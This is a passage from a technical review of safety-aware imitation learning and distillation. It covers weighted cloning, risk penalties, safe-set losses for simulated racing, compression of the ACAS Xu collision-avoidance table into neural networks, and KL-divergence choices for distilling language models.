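C is the run's total estimated cost, with later steps counting slightly less, and β controls how strict the weighting is. At the paper's setting of β = 0.5, increasing a run's total cost by one unit reduces its weight to about one-seventh.

They tested this on six simulated tasks, using 50 marked and 200 unmarked runs for each. In three tasks, a robot had to move fast without exceeding a speed limit, and in the other three it had to avoid hazards. The table shows the average cost of each policy minus that of a reference policy trained with the true costs and rewards, so lower is safer.

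| Task | Plain cloning | SafeMIL | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, speed limit | 14.7 | 1.2 | 6.9 |
| Swimmer, speed limit | 89.8 | 10.2 | 60.4 |
| Ant, speed limit | 38.5 | 0.9 | 25.7 |
| Reaching goals among hazards | 10.3 | 5.6 | 10.3 |
| Circling near a boundary | 83.4 | 39.2 | 4.8 |
| Pressing buttons among hazards | −10.7 | −10.3 | −15.4 |

SafeMIL was the safest method on four tasks. But its cost on the circling task was eight times that of the best alternative, and it did no better than plain cloning on the button task. The added safety sometimes reduced performance, as on the goal task, where the policy earned about 14% less reward than the plain clone.

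Reducing the weight of risky runs does not show the policy what to do instead. If every driver in the data takes a certain corner too fast, the policy has no safe example to copy. Reducing the weight of a whole run also discards good driving, because someone who ran one red light may have driven well for the rest of the trip. Burnwal and colleagues tried weighting individual moments instead of whole runs and got similar results on the two tasks they checked.

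The same three researchers took a different approach a few months later. Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2026), in *OSIL*, keep every unmarked run at full weight and add a penalty for the policy's own expected cost:

−ln π(a | s) + αQ_c(s₀, π(s₀))

The first term is the usual cloning loss for an expert's action a. In the second, Q_c is the estimated total cost of a run that starts in state s₀ with the action the policy chooses. Because the penalty depends on that action, its gradient gives the direction in which to change the action to reduce risk. This direction can differ between situations, which is not possible when a weight multiplies a symmetric loss.

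The strength of the penalty, α, rises automatically when the policy's actions have a higher estimated cost than the recorded ones, and falls when they have a lower one. If the estimated cost of the policy's action is one unit higher than that of the recorded action in every starting state, α is about 2.7 times as large as when the estimated costs are equal.

Across the same six tasks, this policy was nearly 2.8 times as safe as the best alternative tested. In the circling task, its safety declined as the number of marked runs fell from 50 to 5, but it remained ahead of the alternatives. OSIL assumes that most unmarked runs perform well apart from their risks, which may not be true of ordinary records. It also has to estimate the cost of actions absent from the data, and an underestimate would steer the policy toward an untested action.

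### Penalizing the worst runs

A policy can match an expert on average and still fail badly on rare occasions. *RAIL* (Santara, Naik and colleagues, 2017) was an early attempt to address this. They started from generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), in which a second network learns to distinguish the learner's behavior from the expert's, while the learner is trained to make the two indistinguishable. They reported that GAIL policies had very high-cost runs more often than the expert did on several simulated tasks.

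To reduce these, they added the conditional value-at-risk of a run's total cost Z to the training objective. At their setting, this is the average cost of the worst 10% of runs. They calculated it by minimizing the following over an extra number ν:

ν + E[max(Z − ν, 0)] / 0.1

This expression equals the mean of Z plus the nine-to-one pinball loss for predicting Z by ν. The best ν is therefore the 90% quantile of Z, and the penalty acts on the policy only through runs where Z exceeds that quantile. The aim here is to lower conditional value-at-risk rather than predict it, so Gneiting's result that no single loss has it as its best prediction is not an obstacle.

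For a simulated arm that reaches for a target, the worst 10% of runs had an average cost of 6.3 for the expert, 13.3 for GAIL and 9.4 for RAIL. RAIL beat GAIL on all five tasks and the expert on three. But Santara and colleagues calculated each figure from 50 runs, so the worst 10% was only five runs.

Lacotte, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2018) cast doubt on part of this in a follow-up, *Risk-Sensitive Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*. They used the same GAIL software but did not see such poor results in the worst runs. This did not surprise them, because the only randomness in the simulated tasks came from the policy's own choices. They also corrected an apparent error in one of RAIL's gradients and noted that RAIL ignores how much risk the expert accepts, because it compares the learner's worst runs with the expert's average behavior.

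They nevertheless proved a result that supports the underlying concern. If the learner's average behavior differs from the expert's by δ, the average cost of their worst runs can differ by δ/α or more, where α is the share of runs that counts as worst. For the worst 10% of runs, δ/α is ten times δ.

Lacotte and colleagues then added noise to four tasks and trained a version that matches the expert's risk. In a pole-balancing task, the average reward over the worst 30% of runs was 109 for GAIL, 163 for RAIL, 208 for their version and 294 for the expert. Penalizing the worst runs seems to help when outcomes are random. But the learner must act during training and have enough bad runs to learn from, which in a real car would be crashes or near misses.

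### A penalty for leaving the safe set

Cao, Joa and Borrelli put the dangerous direction directly into the cloning loss:

‖π − expert‖² − λ ln p(safe)

The first term is the squared difference between the policy's action and the expert's. In the second term, p(safe) is the estimated probability that the action leads to a safe state. A state is safe if some sequence of further actions reaches the goal from it without leaving the track. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty.

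On a wide, straight section of track, every action close to the expert's is safe, so p(safe) is near 1, its logarithm is near zero, and the policy copies the expert. Beside a wall, p(safe) falls as the car steers toward the wall, so the loss rises on whichever side the wall is on.

The resulting margin is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose the action is a single number, larger values are more dangerous, and p(safe) falls along an S-shaped logistic curve with steepness k. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero puts the best action below the expert's by

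λk(1 − p)/2

where p is the probability of safety at the chosen action. The policy thus leaves almost no margin when it is confident that an action is safe and a larger one as the risk grows. If a simple network cannot copy the expert exactly, the penalty also pushes the remaining error toward the safe side.

Two other networks supply p(safe) during training. One predicts the next state from the current state and action, and the other estimates whether that next state is safe. Both use the car's full state, even if the policy sees only camera images. After training, the car runs only the policy.

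The safety estimator needs examples of safe and unsafe states, and Cao and colleagues found a way to label them automatically:

1. Let a mixture of the expert and the learner drive, with the expert's share shrinking over time as in DAgger, and record both successful and failed runs.
2. Label every state in a successful run as safe, since the car did reach the goal from there.
3. For each state in a failed run, find the successful states within a distance ρ. If the state lies inside the smallest convex shape that contains them, discard it, because it was probably safe too.
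4. Label the remaining states from failed runs as unsafe.

The third step is necessary because a car that crashes at the fourth corner may have been safe at the first. Where the boundary of the safe region curves inward, a large ρ discards some states that really were unsafe, which removes warnings the policy needs. A small ρ finds too few neighbors and leaves safe states labeled unsafe, which makes the policy too cautious, so errors in choosing ρ are not equally harmful in both directions.

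In the hardest driving-simulator test of the method, the policy had to race using a front-facing camera and measurements of its own motion, while the direction of sunlight changed between runs. It completed 50 laps in a row within about 80 epochs of training. A policy with the same architecture, trained by plain cloning and DAgger, never completed more than 10 in a row.

The safer policy averaged 5.67 seconds a lap, 18% longer than the expert's 4.81. Part of that gap probably comes from the learner's use of a camera rather than from caution, because the expert knew the car's exact state. When the learner also knew the exact state, its average lap time was similar to the expert's. Plain cloning is not a useful comparison for the camera race because it rarely stayed on the track.

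The evaluation also somewhat favored the policy. Every test began from the same position, and training stopped the second time the policy completed 50 laps. Cao and colleagues repeatedly saw performance peak at around 100 epochs, so a policy trained for longer might have done worse. However, they also found fewer failures across repeated runs with other settings.

### Why a finite penalty leaves some violation

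Cao and Borrelli later examined a related penalty, λ/2 times the squared distance between the policy's action and the nearest safe action. If the expert's actions are unsafe, no finite λ completely removes the policy's safety violations.

Suppose any action up to 0 is safe and the expert chose 1. For an action u above 0, the combined loss is

½(u − 1)² + ½λu²

The combined loss is lowest at u = 1/(1 + λ), which puts the policy 0.09 outside the safe set when λ is 10 and 0.0099 outside when λ is 100. At the boundary, the penalty has zero slope while the imitation loss still pulls toward the expert at full strength, so the two balance only some distance past the boundary. Cao and Borrelli show that in general this distance equals the strength of the imitation pull divided by λ, so it shrinks in proportion to 1/λ.

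Penalizing the distance itself, rather than its square, would avoid this problem. In the example, any λ of at least 1 would hold the action exactly at 0. But the penalty's slope changes abruptly at the boundary, which makes training less smooth.

Raising λ makes training harder. In Cao and Borrelli's analysis, gradient descent stays stable if its step is smaller than 2/(1 + λ), so raising λ from 1 to 100 shrinks the largest stable step about fiftyfold. The policy then learns to imitate much more slowly.

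They measured both effects on a simple problem with a known best solution, in which a controller plans 20 steps of motion along a line. A controller that ignored the limits on speed, position and force would have broken them in about 70% of the training situations. After 4,000 training steps with a penalty, 49% of test runs broke the limits at λ = 10, compared with 10% at λ = 100 and 1% at λ = 1,000. But the plans at λ = 1,000 were further from the best solution than those at λ = 100.

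### Alternating imitation and safety steps

Cao and Borrelli instead train for the two goals in separate steps rather than adding them together. Training takes one ordinary imitation step, followed by several safety steps. In each safety step, a filter finds the safe action nearest to the one the policy currently proposes, and an update to the network's parameters moves its output closer to that action.

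Suppose an imitation step takes the action in the earlier example from 0 to 0.1, and each safety step halves the distance to the safe set. After eight safety steps, the action is about 0.0004 outside the set. Adding safety steps therefore reduces the remaining violation without requiring a smaller imitation step.

If the policy can't reproduce all the corrected actions at once, keeping the targets fixed during a block of safety steps can leave training stuck outside the safe set. Recomputing the nearest safe action before every step avoids this, because the policy can settle on any safe action instead of one particular set of targets. Cao and Borrelli prove that violations in the training situations then approach zero as the number of safety steps grows, provided each step moves the actions consistently toward safety.

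On the planning problem, this approach broke the limits in at most 1% of runs, with between 1,200 and 3,800 training steps in total.

The main test was a simulated race on an L-shaped track, with full information about the car's state. The expert, a controller that plans ahead, provided new labels through DAgger. The safety filter tried 57 actions around the proposed one. It accepted an action if a backup controller could then brake and steer toward the centerline without leaving a slightly narrowed track during the next 15 steps. Each trained network had to drive without the filter from 120 starting positions, for up to 12 laps. A violation meant leaving the track or turning more than 90 degrees away from its direction.

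| Driver | Episodes with a violation | Average lap |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 25.8% | 5.171 s |
| Expert with the safety filter | 0% | 5.219 s |
| Plain cloning | 15.3% | 5.144 s |
| Cloning the filtered expert | 6.7% | 5.189 s |
| Penalty, λ = 0.1 (its best weight) | 5.8% | 5.136 s |
| Penalty, λ = 10 | 20.7% | 5.209 s |
| Alternating steps, λ = 10 | 1.0% | 5.139 s |

Alternating steps reduced violations from 15.3% to 1.0% without increasing lap times. In this method, λ only scales the size of the safety steps. The lap times cover only laps completed before the first violation, so they exclude any time lost to a crash.

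Cloning the filtered expert did not produce a safe policy, even though all the training labels came from a driver that never left the track. A filter changes an unsafe action as little as possible, so the corrected action lies at the edge of the filter's safe set, with no margin for error. The clone cannot reproduce every label exactly, and its symmetric loss penalizes an error toward the wall no more than an equal error away from it. Some of its actions therefore fall outside the safe set.

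Raising the penalty weight from 0.1 to 10 made laps slower and violations more frequent, the opposite of what the 1/λ formula suggests. The formula applies only if training reaches the minimum of the combined loss, which a larger λ makes less likely. When Cao and Borrelli reduced the training step to suit the larger weight, the policy barely learned to drive and broke the limits in 75% of episodes.

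Side effects probably contributed too. A network uses the same parameters in every situation, so a correction beside one wall also changes its steering elsewhere. With a large λ, these unwanted changes can outweigh what the network learns from the expert, which would explain both the slower laps and the extra violations. The size of the increase in violations is uncertain because one of the six networks trained at λ = 10 accounts for almost half of them. Without that network, the rate would be 12.7%.

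Extra computation does not explain the advantage of alternating. With the same number of safety calculations, the penalty method still had violations in 5.7% of episodes and averaged 5.19 seconds a lap. However, the two methods used different optimization algorithms for the safety part, which could account for some of the difference.

The new method also needs a large enough weight, λ. With λ at 1 or below, it had violations in 12.7% of episodes, and at 0.1 it did worse than the penalty. At 10 and 100, the rate was 1.2%. A designer therefore still has to choose λ, but too high a value seems to do little harm, at least within the tested range.

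### The improvement came from the data

Cao and Borrelli's analysis shows that their theory does not explain the racing result. The proof requires each safety step to move the policy's actions mainly toward the safe set, and this condition was not met in the race. The filter corrected only 6 to 7.5% of the situations used in the safety steps, and between 88 and 95% of the resulting change in the policy's output was in situations that needed no correction.

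To find the real cause, they trained a new policy by plain cloning on the data that DAgger had collected during a run with alternating steps. Its training included no safety steps, yet it had violations in only 3.6% of episodes, compared with 2.5% for the policies trained with the same version of alternating steps. A policy trained the same way on data from a plain-cloning run had violations in 30.6%.

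Most of the improvement thus came from the situations the safer learner reached. The safety steps were largest early in training, when they influenced which situations the car reached. The expert then labeled those situations, and its actions there were safer to imitate. The learner's actions determine what it encounters next and therefore what it learns from, so the third difficulty with policies was helpful here.

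The result may not carry over to a fixed set of demonstrations, where the learner's behavior cannot change the data. It is also unclear whether the penalty did worse because it collected poorer data, since Cao and Borrelli did not retrain policies on the data from those runs. Anyone using one of these methods with DAgger can repeat their test by training a plain clone on the final data. If the clone is nearly as safe, collecting better data may help more than changing the loss further.

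Both racing studies took place entirely in simulation, and a violation rate of 1% is still high for a real vehicle. Each twelve-lap episode takes about a minute, so seven violations in 720 episodes is roughly one per hour and three-quarters of driving. Cao and Borrelli recommend keeping a safety filter as a fallback. In their race, adding one to the expert removed every violation and made its laps only 0.9% slower, a worthwhile tradeoff if the car has the sensors and computing power to run the filter.

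## Compressing a table of action scores: aircraft collision avoidance

The Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X) is a family of systems that advise pilots how to avoid other aircraft. ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, gives one of five advisories each second: clear of conflict (no turn is necessary), weak left, weak right, strong left, or strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3.

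Engineers set penalties for near collisions and disruptive alerts and modeled how encounters develop, rather than writing these rules by hand. A computer then scored every advisory in every situation, giving higher scores to those likely to lead to smaller penalties. The system gives the advisory with the highest score.

Seven quantities describe a situation, including the distance between the aircraft, their speeds and the previous advisory. The table has five scores for each of 120 million combinations, and these 600 million scores take up over 2 GB even after engineers thinned the table by a factor of 180. Older aircraft computers cannot hold that much, and certifying new ones is slow and expensive. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, therefore trained a 2.4 MB neural network to reproduce the scores.

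This is distillation with a table as the teacher, although the KL divergence does not apply directly because the table contains scores instead of probabilities. The student can train on every situation in the table, but it has only about one parameter for every thousand scores, so some error is unavoidable.

### Why squared error changes the advice

In many situations the best and second-best advisories have nearly equal scores, so a small error in either score can reverse their order. When Julian and colleagues trained with squared error, the network reproduced the scores accurately but kept only 72 to 74% of the table's turning advisories.

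ACAS Xu needs each advisory's score, so a classifier trained to predict only the best advisory would not be enough. Its sensors are imprecise, so it averages each advisory's score over several possible positions of the other aircraft. When several aircraft are nearby, it combines the scores calculated for each one.

Their solution was an asymmetric squared error. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, give a later version as a formula. Let e be the network's score for an advisory minus the table's score, and N the number of advisories. The loss for each advisory is

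e² when the best advisory's score is too high or another advisory's score is too low

c(e² + |e|) when another advisory's score is too high

c(N − 1)(e² + |e|) when the best advisory's score is too low

They set c to 40. With five advisories, the multiplier is 160 for underrating the best one and 40 for overrating any of the other four. The factor N − 1 compensates for each situation having four other advisories but only one best one.

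The 2018 loss had the multipliers but not the |e| term, which strengthens the correction when errors are small. With this term, a penalized error adds c(1 + 1/|e|) times as much to the loss as a harmless error of the same size on the same kind of advisory, and four times that for the best advisory. For any other advisory, the ratio is 44 when the error is 10 and 440 when it is 0.1. The loss is most asymmetric for small errors, which can reverse the order of two close scores.

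Here is one situation with invented scores, and two networks that make equally large errors:

| Advisory | Table | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak left | −2.0 | −2.2 | −1.8 |
| Strong left | −2.2 | −2.0 | −2.4 |
| Weak right | −5.0 | −5.0 | −5.0 |
| Strong right | −5.5 | −5.5 | −5.5 |
| Clear of conflict | −6.0 | −6.0 | −6.0 |

Both networks have a total squared error of 0.08, but Network A advises a strong left turn where the table advises a weak one. Under the asymmetric loss, Network A's error on the weak turn adds 160 × 0.24 = 38.4 and its error on the strong turn adds 40 × 0.24 = 9.6, for a total of 48. Network B's total is still 0.08.

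The formula penalizes the error in each advisory's score separately, without comparing scores. Underrating the best advisory by 0.2 adds a penalty of 38.4 even if the next score is 30 points lower and the error could not change the advice. The loss also treats the other four advisories alike regardless of their order, so it protects only the choice of best advisory.

### A copy that outperformed the table

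With the asymmetric loss, the network kept 90 to 94% of the turning advisories. Its advice differed from the table's in 2.02% of all the situations in the table. Decision trees, the best alternative Julian and colleagues tried, got more than 6% wrong, even at sizes up to 100 MB.

In 1.5 million simulated encounters with noisy sensors, the probability of a near collision was 1.272 × 10⁻⁴ with the network and 1.546 × 10⁻⁴ with the table. If every encounter counts equally, that is about 191 near collisions with the network and 232 with the table. The network also gave alerts in slightly fewer encounters (53.1% compared with 55.5%) and reversed the direction of its advice slightly less often.

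The network can outperform the table it was trained to copy because the table covers only a grid of situations. Between grid points, the table-based system uses the scores of the nearest point, whereas the network's scores change smoothly. In one simulated encounter, the network issued a turn command seven seconds earlier than the table did and avoided a near collision.

The network took 50 times as long as the table to produce an advisory, too long for old hardware that may have to track 30 aircraft. Julian and colleagues replaced it with 45 small networks, one for each combination of previous advisory and time until the aircraft reach the same altitude. Only one runs at a time, so the small networks were slightly faster than the table.

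### A wider gap that resisted tuning

The 45 networks reversed their advice more often than expected in simulation. Part of the cause was the loss itself.

Designers tune ACAS Xu by adjusting the scores while the system is running. For example, after a strong turn they lower the scores for weak turns and clear of conflict, so that the strong turn does not end too early. Suppose the previous advisory in the invented example was a strong left turn, and the adjustment is 0.3. In the table, the weak left turn falls to −2.3, so the strong left turn now has the highest score, at −2.2. In Network B, the weak left turn falls only to −2.1, which is still higher than the strong left turn's −2.4. Network B gave the right advice before tuning but not after, because its errors had widened the gap between the two scores from 0.2 to 0.6.

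The asymmetric loss encourages this widening because it only lightly penalizes overrating the best advisory and underrating the others. The remedy was to work out which advisory is best after tuning and treat that one as the best in the loss, while still training the network on the original scores. In the example, the strong left turn becomes the best advisory, so both of Network B's errors incur the larger penalty and its loss rises from 0.08 to 48.

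This ties the network to one set of tuning costs. If designers later change those costs substantially, they may have to retrain it, as with any model that has its costs built into training.

Julian and colleagues also removed an abrupt drop in the scores. After a turning advisory, the table penalized the "clear of conflict" advisory if the aircraft were still due to pass within 4,000 feet of each other. When the aircraft were far apart, this penalty reduced the advisory's score from about zero to −15 or lower. The network fit this drop badly, and training on it made the network's other scores less accurate. Since a short formula determines where the penalty applies, the researchers trained the network without the penalty and subtracted it from the output afterwards.

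They tested each change in 10 million simulated encounters. The table of scores had changed since the first test to reduce split alerts, in which the system declares an encounter clear and then has to alert again. The two sets of results are therefore not comparable.

| System | Near collisions (× 10⁻⁴) | Alerts | Reversals | Split alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updated table | 1.472 | 67.1% | 2.7% | 9.7% |
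| First 45 networks | 1.846 | 56.7% | 4.8% | 7.0% |
| Abrupt drop removed | 1.564 | 61.0% | 4.4% | 7.5% |
| Tuned advice used in the loss | 1.451 | 65.1% | 3.1% | 8.0% |

The first 45 networks had 25% more near collisions than the table, and the two changes together eliminated that increase. The final networks had 1.4% fewer near collisions than the table, a difference small enough to be due to chance. They still reversed their advice more often than the table did, in 3.1% of encounters compared with 2.7%.

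### Protecting a ranking or preventing harm

Unlike in the braking example, the multipliers in this loss depend on whether an advisory is the table's best, not on which action it is. If the network selects "clear of conflict" when the best advisory is a strong turn, the aircraft may collide. The reverse mistake only causes a needless maneuver, but its loss is the same when the scores and errors are the same size.

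The judgment that a collision is worse than a needless turn is already in the table, because the engineers' penalties determined its scores. Where missing an alert is very dangerous, clear of conflict scores far below the turns. Rank-preserving distillation takes that judgment as given and tries to keep the teacher's first choice first. Harm-weighted distillation would instead penalize each change of action by the harm it does. With a* for the teacher's choice and â for the student's, the table offers a direct measure of that harm:

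Q(s, a*) − Q(s, â)

Here Q(s, a) is the table's score for advisory a in situation s. The difference is how much worse the expected outcome is if the student chooses once and the table makes every later decision. It resembles the quantity that Ross and colleagues bound in their analysis of DAgger. In the invented example, the difference for the wrong turn is only 0.2. If clear of conflict scored −40 and a turn −2, the difference for wrongly choosing clear of conflict would be 38. Counting matching advisories would record one mistake in each case.

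Training on the scores captures part of this difference. To reverse two scores that are 38 apart, the network's errors must add up to at least 38. If the errors are split evenly between the two advisories, the asymmetric loss is about 76,000, compared with 22 when the scores are 0.2 apart. A classifier trained only on the best advisory gets no information about the gap between scores.

If the scores are right, they already account for the danger of missed alerts, and a further penalty would count it twice. But the loss does not push the network's remaining mistakes toward caution. The first 45 networks gave fewer alerts than the table and had more near collisions. The large network also gave fewer alerts than its table but had fewer near collisions, so fewer alerts are not always more dangerous. A high rate of agreement with the table does not show whether a network will have more or fewer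 near collisions.

### Proofs about the networks

Simulations cover only a sample of encounters, so the ACAS Xu networks became a test case for formal verification, which proves statements about every input in a given range. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) checked ten properties on an early set of 45 networks. Their algorithm searches for an input that violates a property, and if it can show that none exists, the property holds.

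They proved, for instance, that none of the 42 relevant networks outputs "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. For another property, they found an input where a network's output differed from the table's. Checking the first property on all the networks took about 110 hours of computation, and four of the 45 checks ran out of time. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, still list ACAS Xu networks among the benchmarks for such tools.

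These properties concern single advisories, but a collision depends on a sequence of advisories and on how the aircraft move. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) worked backwards from near collisions to find encounters that lead to them. It assumed perfect sensors, instant obedience to every advisory and another aircraft that flies straight. The method found near collisions within a minute.

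In one case, a slow aircraft had already left the path of a much faster one approaching from behind. Following the network's instruction, the slow aircraft turned, and about a minute later the turn brought it back into the other's path, causing a collision that would not have happened without the system.

Such cases are rare enough for random tests to miss. In Bak and Tran's batches of 1.5 million simulations, near collisions averaged about 17 per batch when the aircraft stayed at the same altitude, but only 0.07 when their altitudes were converging. They proved safety for a version that rounds its inputs to a grid, provided its own aircraft flies at 1,000 feet per second or more. They analyzed the networks but not the table, so their results do not show how many of the failures came from copying. In one case the network ordered a turn as soon as the other aircraft came within range, and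 the slow aircraft still could not get away, so a more accurate copy might not have helped.

Related networks that tell aircraft to climb or descend have had mixed results. Julian and Kochenderfer proved that their open-source vertical system avoids near collisions with aircraft in level flight, provided pilots' responses stay within certain limits. When they allowed a three-second delay in the pilot's response, near collisions became possible because the network kept reversing its advice. A rule against second reversals fixed this.

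Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, checked a different set of vertical networks, also for level flight. They left "clear of conflict" out of the analysis and examined the networks' other advice after each of eight previous advisories. They proved this advice safe after two of them, "do not climb" and "do not descend", and found dangerous advice after the other six. In one example, the network reversed a climb into a descent and caused a near collision six seconds later. Julian and Kochenderfer tested only situations their system could reach from the start of an encounter, while Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer tested every situation from which a collision was still avoidable. This stricter test may explain part of the difference in results.

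### When an accurate copy is enough

Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, remove all copying errors, at least on the table's grid. They run the network on every situation in the table and store the correct advisory wherever the network is wrong. The system checks these corrections first and uses the network only if none applies.

They applied this to open-source horizontal and vertical systems, which are much smaller than the real ones. The horizontal networks were right in 99.65% of situations, and the networks and corrections together used 4.8 MB. The vertical networks were right in 97.77%, but their corrections brought the total to 223 MB. The system rounds positions between grid points to the nearest one, so the guarantee does not cover an aircraft's exact position.

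Christensen and colleagues trained their final networks on the best advisory alone. In most of their tests, this left far fewer errors to store than training on the scores did. But they trained on the scores with ordinary squared error and did not test the asymmetric loss. Without scores, the system also cannot average over uncertain positions, combine advice about several aircraft or respond to later tuning as ACAS Xu does.

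A perfect copy of an unsafe teacher is also unsafe. Teuber and colleagues note that earlier research had found safety problems in the original ACAS X proposal. If the teacher's costs are wrong, the designer has to change them before distillation or add a separate measure of harm to the loss. Julian and Kochenderfer changed the costs. They could prove their horizontal system safe only if both aircraft kept almost exactly to the assumed turn rates, so they lowered the penalty for alerts in the table and trained new networks. The proof then held even when turn rates were off by 0.2 degrees per second, but the system gave more alerts.

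Preserving the ranking is therefore enough when the teacher's scores reflect the right costs and the student confuses only actions with nearly equal scores. Many teachers provide no such scores. A recording of a human driver shows what the driver did, but not how much worse the alternatives would have been, so the designer has to estimate those costs separately.

Where scores exist, it helps to test the teacher and student on the same dangerous encounters. If only the student fails, the copying needs improvement, but if both fail, the designer should reconsider the penalties behind the scores.

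## Distilling a teacher's probabilities

Few teachers come with a table of scores like the one for ACAS Xu. A language model gives a probability for every possible next token instead, and a student can learn to match those probabilities. The loss is usually the KL divergence from the first section, KL(q ‖ p), with q for the teacher's probabilities and p for the student's. This direction is called forward KL. Exchanging the two gives reverse KL:

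KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(a) ln (p(a) / q(a))

Forward KL averages over the teacher's outputs. It becomes very large if the student almost never produces something the teacher often does, but stays fairly small if the student adds outputs of its own. Reverse KL averages over the student's outputs, so it penalizes additions much more than omissions. A student too small to match a teacher distribution with two peaks therefore covers both peaks under forward KL but settles near one under reverse KL.

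The direction of the KL divergence matters only when the student cannot match its teacher exactly. *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026) points out that an exact match requires enough capacity and perfect optimization, which language models rarely have.

Neither direction of KL divergence weights errors by the harm they cause, and designers use both even where some errors are clearly more harmful than others. In *Knowledge distillation across teacher architectures for compact diabetic retinopathy grading* (2026), a small model learns to grade eye disease from images. Its loss puts a weight of 0.7 on forward KL and 0.3 on unweighted cross-entropy with the correct grade. It therefore penalizes missing advanced disease no more than an equally confident false alarm.

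### A worked example

Suppose a model has only two possible outputs, one harmful and one safe. The teacher produces the harmful one 0.1% of the time and the student 10% of the time. Then

forward KL = 0.001 ln(0.001/0.1) + 0.999 ln(0.999/0.9) = 0.10

reverse KL = 0.1 ln(0.1/0.001) + 0.9 ln(0.9/0.999) = 0.37

The unit is the nat, which goes with natural logarithms. The table adds two variations.

| Teacher's harmful outputs | Student's harmful outputs | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
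|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% | 0.10 | 0.37 |
| 10% | 0.1% | 0.37 | 0.10 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 0.10 | 0.37 |

Swapping teacher and student, as in the second row, swaps the two KL values. The third row keeps the probabilities of the first but exchanges the labels "harmful" and "safe", which changes neither value because KL doesn't depend on which output is harmful. Yet the student in the first row is a hundred times as likely as its teacher to cause harm, while the student in the third row is safer than its teacher.

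Reverse KL penalizes the dangerous student more in the first row, which makes it the safer choice when the danger lies in doing something the teacher rarely does. Forward KL is safer when the danger lies in leaving something out. Suppose the teacher adds a warning about drug interactions to 10% of its answers and the student adds one to only 0.1%. Forward KL is then 0.37 and reverse KL is only 0.10.

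### Mixtures of the two directions

Most early work on distillation used forward KL. Gu, Dong and colleagues (2023) argued in *MiniLLM* that it suits classifiers, which have few possible outputs, but not models that write text. A small student cannot cover everything a large teacher might write, so forward KL leads it to put probability on text the teacher would almost never produce. They instead used reverse KL and trained the student on its own responses, with the teacher's probabilities as the score. This score favored empty responses and repeated phrases, so they corrected for length and let the teacher choose some of the tokens during training. Their students had up to 7 billion parameters and beat the standard methods on all five instruction-following datasets.

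*On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023) introduced generalized knowledge distillation, which has two adjustable settings. One controls how much of the training text comes from the student, and the other, β, shifts the loss from resembling forward KL divergence to resembling reverse KL divergence. In one test on math word problems, a teacher solved 20.5% and a student of the same architecture and size solved 14.4% before distillation. The distilled students outperformed the teacher, and those trained on their own text did best.

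The best β depends on the metric. *DP-OPD* (2026) tried five values and measured the students' perplexity, which is lower when a model gives real text a higher probability. Perplexity rose from 30.6 at the forward end to 34.3 at the reverse end, which is unsurprising because a model that covers everything that might come next tends to have lower perplexity.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *ABKD*, put both directions into a larger family, the α-β divergences:

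−(1/αβ) Σ [q(a)^α p(a)^β − (α/(α+β)) q(a)^(α+β) − (β/(α+β)) p(a)^(α+β)]

The divergence becomes forward KL as α approaches 1 and β approaches 0, and reverse KL as α approaches 0 and β approaches 1. A larger β puts more weight on outputs to which the student already gives a high probability, and a smaller α puts more weight on large mismatches. When Wang and colleagues distilled a 1.5-billion-parameter model into a 0.1-billion-parameter one, intermediate settings beat forward and reverse KL by 0.81 to 3.31 points on five instruction-following tests.

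The gains over other mixtures are smaller. On two sets of benchmarks in *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation* (2026), the α-β version beat the Jensen-Shannon divergence, an older compromise between the two directions, by about half a point or less on average. No single setting of α and β can reproduce the method in *Distilling What Matters* (2026), which switches between forward-like and reverse-like behavior token by token, depending on whether the teacher or the student is more confident.

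All of these losses depend only on the two probabilities for each output, so relabeling the outputs still doesn't change the loss. For example, all three rows of the table have a divergence of 0.17 when α and β are both 0.5. The choice of loss can still affect safety by accident. Wang and colleagues show that reverse KL tends to make small probabilities smaller and large ones larger, which could remove a rare harmful output or a rare warning.

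### Putting harm into the divergence

The most obvious remedy is to multiply each term of forward KL by a cost w(a), as in cost-weighted training. The best student then has probabilities proportional to w(a)q(a). In a detector, this raises the reported risk, so the alarm sounds sooner. But a language model usually samples its outputs from its probabilities. Giving a harmful output a weight of 99, and all others a weight of 1, would make the student produce it 9% of the time instead of 0.1%. A model that generates text therefore needs the larger weights on safe outputs.

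Distillation also allows something that ordinary labels do not. The teacher's exact probability is available during training, so the loss can depend on whether the student's probability of harm is too high or too low. Let q_H and p_H be the total probabilities that teacher and student give to harmful outputs. Forward KL splits into three parts:

KL(q ‖ p) = KL(q_H ‖ p_H) + q_H × KL_harmful + (1 − q_H) × KL_safe

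The first part compares only the overall probabilities of harm. KL_harmful and KL_safe compare how teacher and student divide their probability among the outputs within each group. A cost-weighted divergence multiplies the first part by c:

D(q ‖ p) = c × KL(q_H ‖ p_H) + q_H × KL_harmful + (1 − q_H) × KL_safe

c = r if p_H is above q_H, and 1 otherwise

Here r is the cost ratio. At r = 9, the dangerous student in the first row of the table has a loss of 0.90, while the student that is safer than its teacher still has a loss of 0.10.

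This loss is zero only when student and teacher agree, so a student that can match its teacher is as well calibrated as the teacher. A weaker student will give too low a probability of harm. Suppose it cannot distinguish two equally common kinds of prompt, and the teacher's probability of a harmful output is 0.1% for one and 10% for the other. Ordinary forward KL is lowest when the student gives both the average, 5.05%. With r at 9, this loss is lowest at (9 × 0.1% + 10%)/10, or about 1.1%, which is an expectile of the teacher's probabilities, weighted toward the lower one.

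When the student generates text, the loss is meant to lower the probability of harm. If someone also uses p_H as a forecast, for instance to decide which prompts need human review, that forecast will be nearly five times too low on average.

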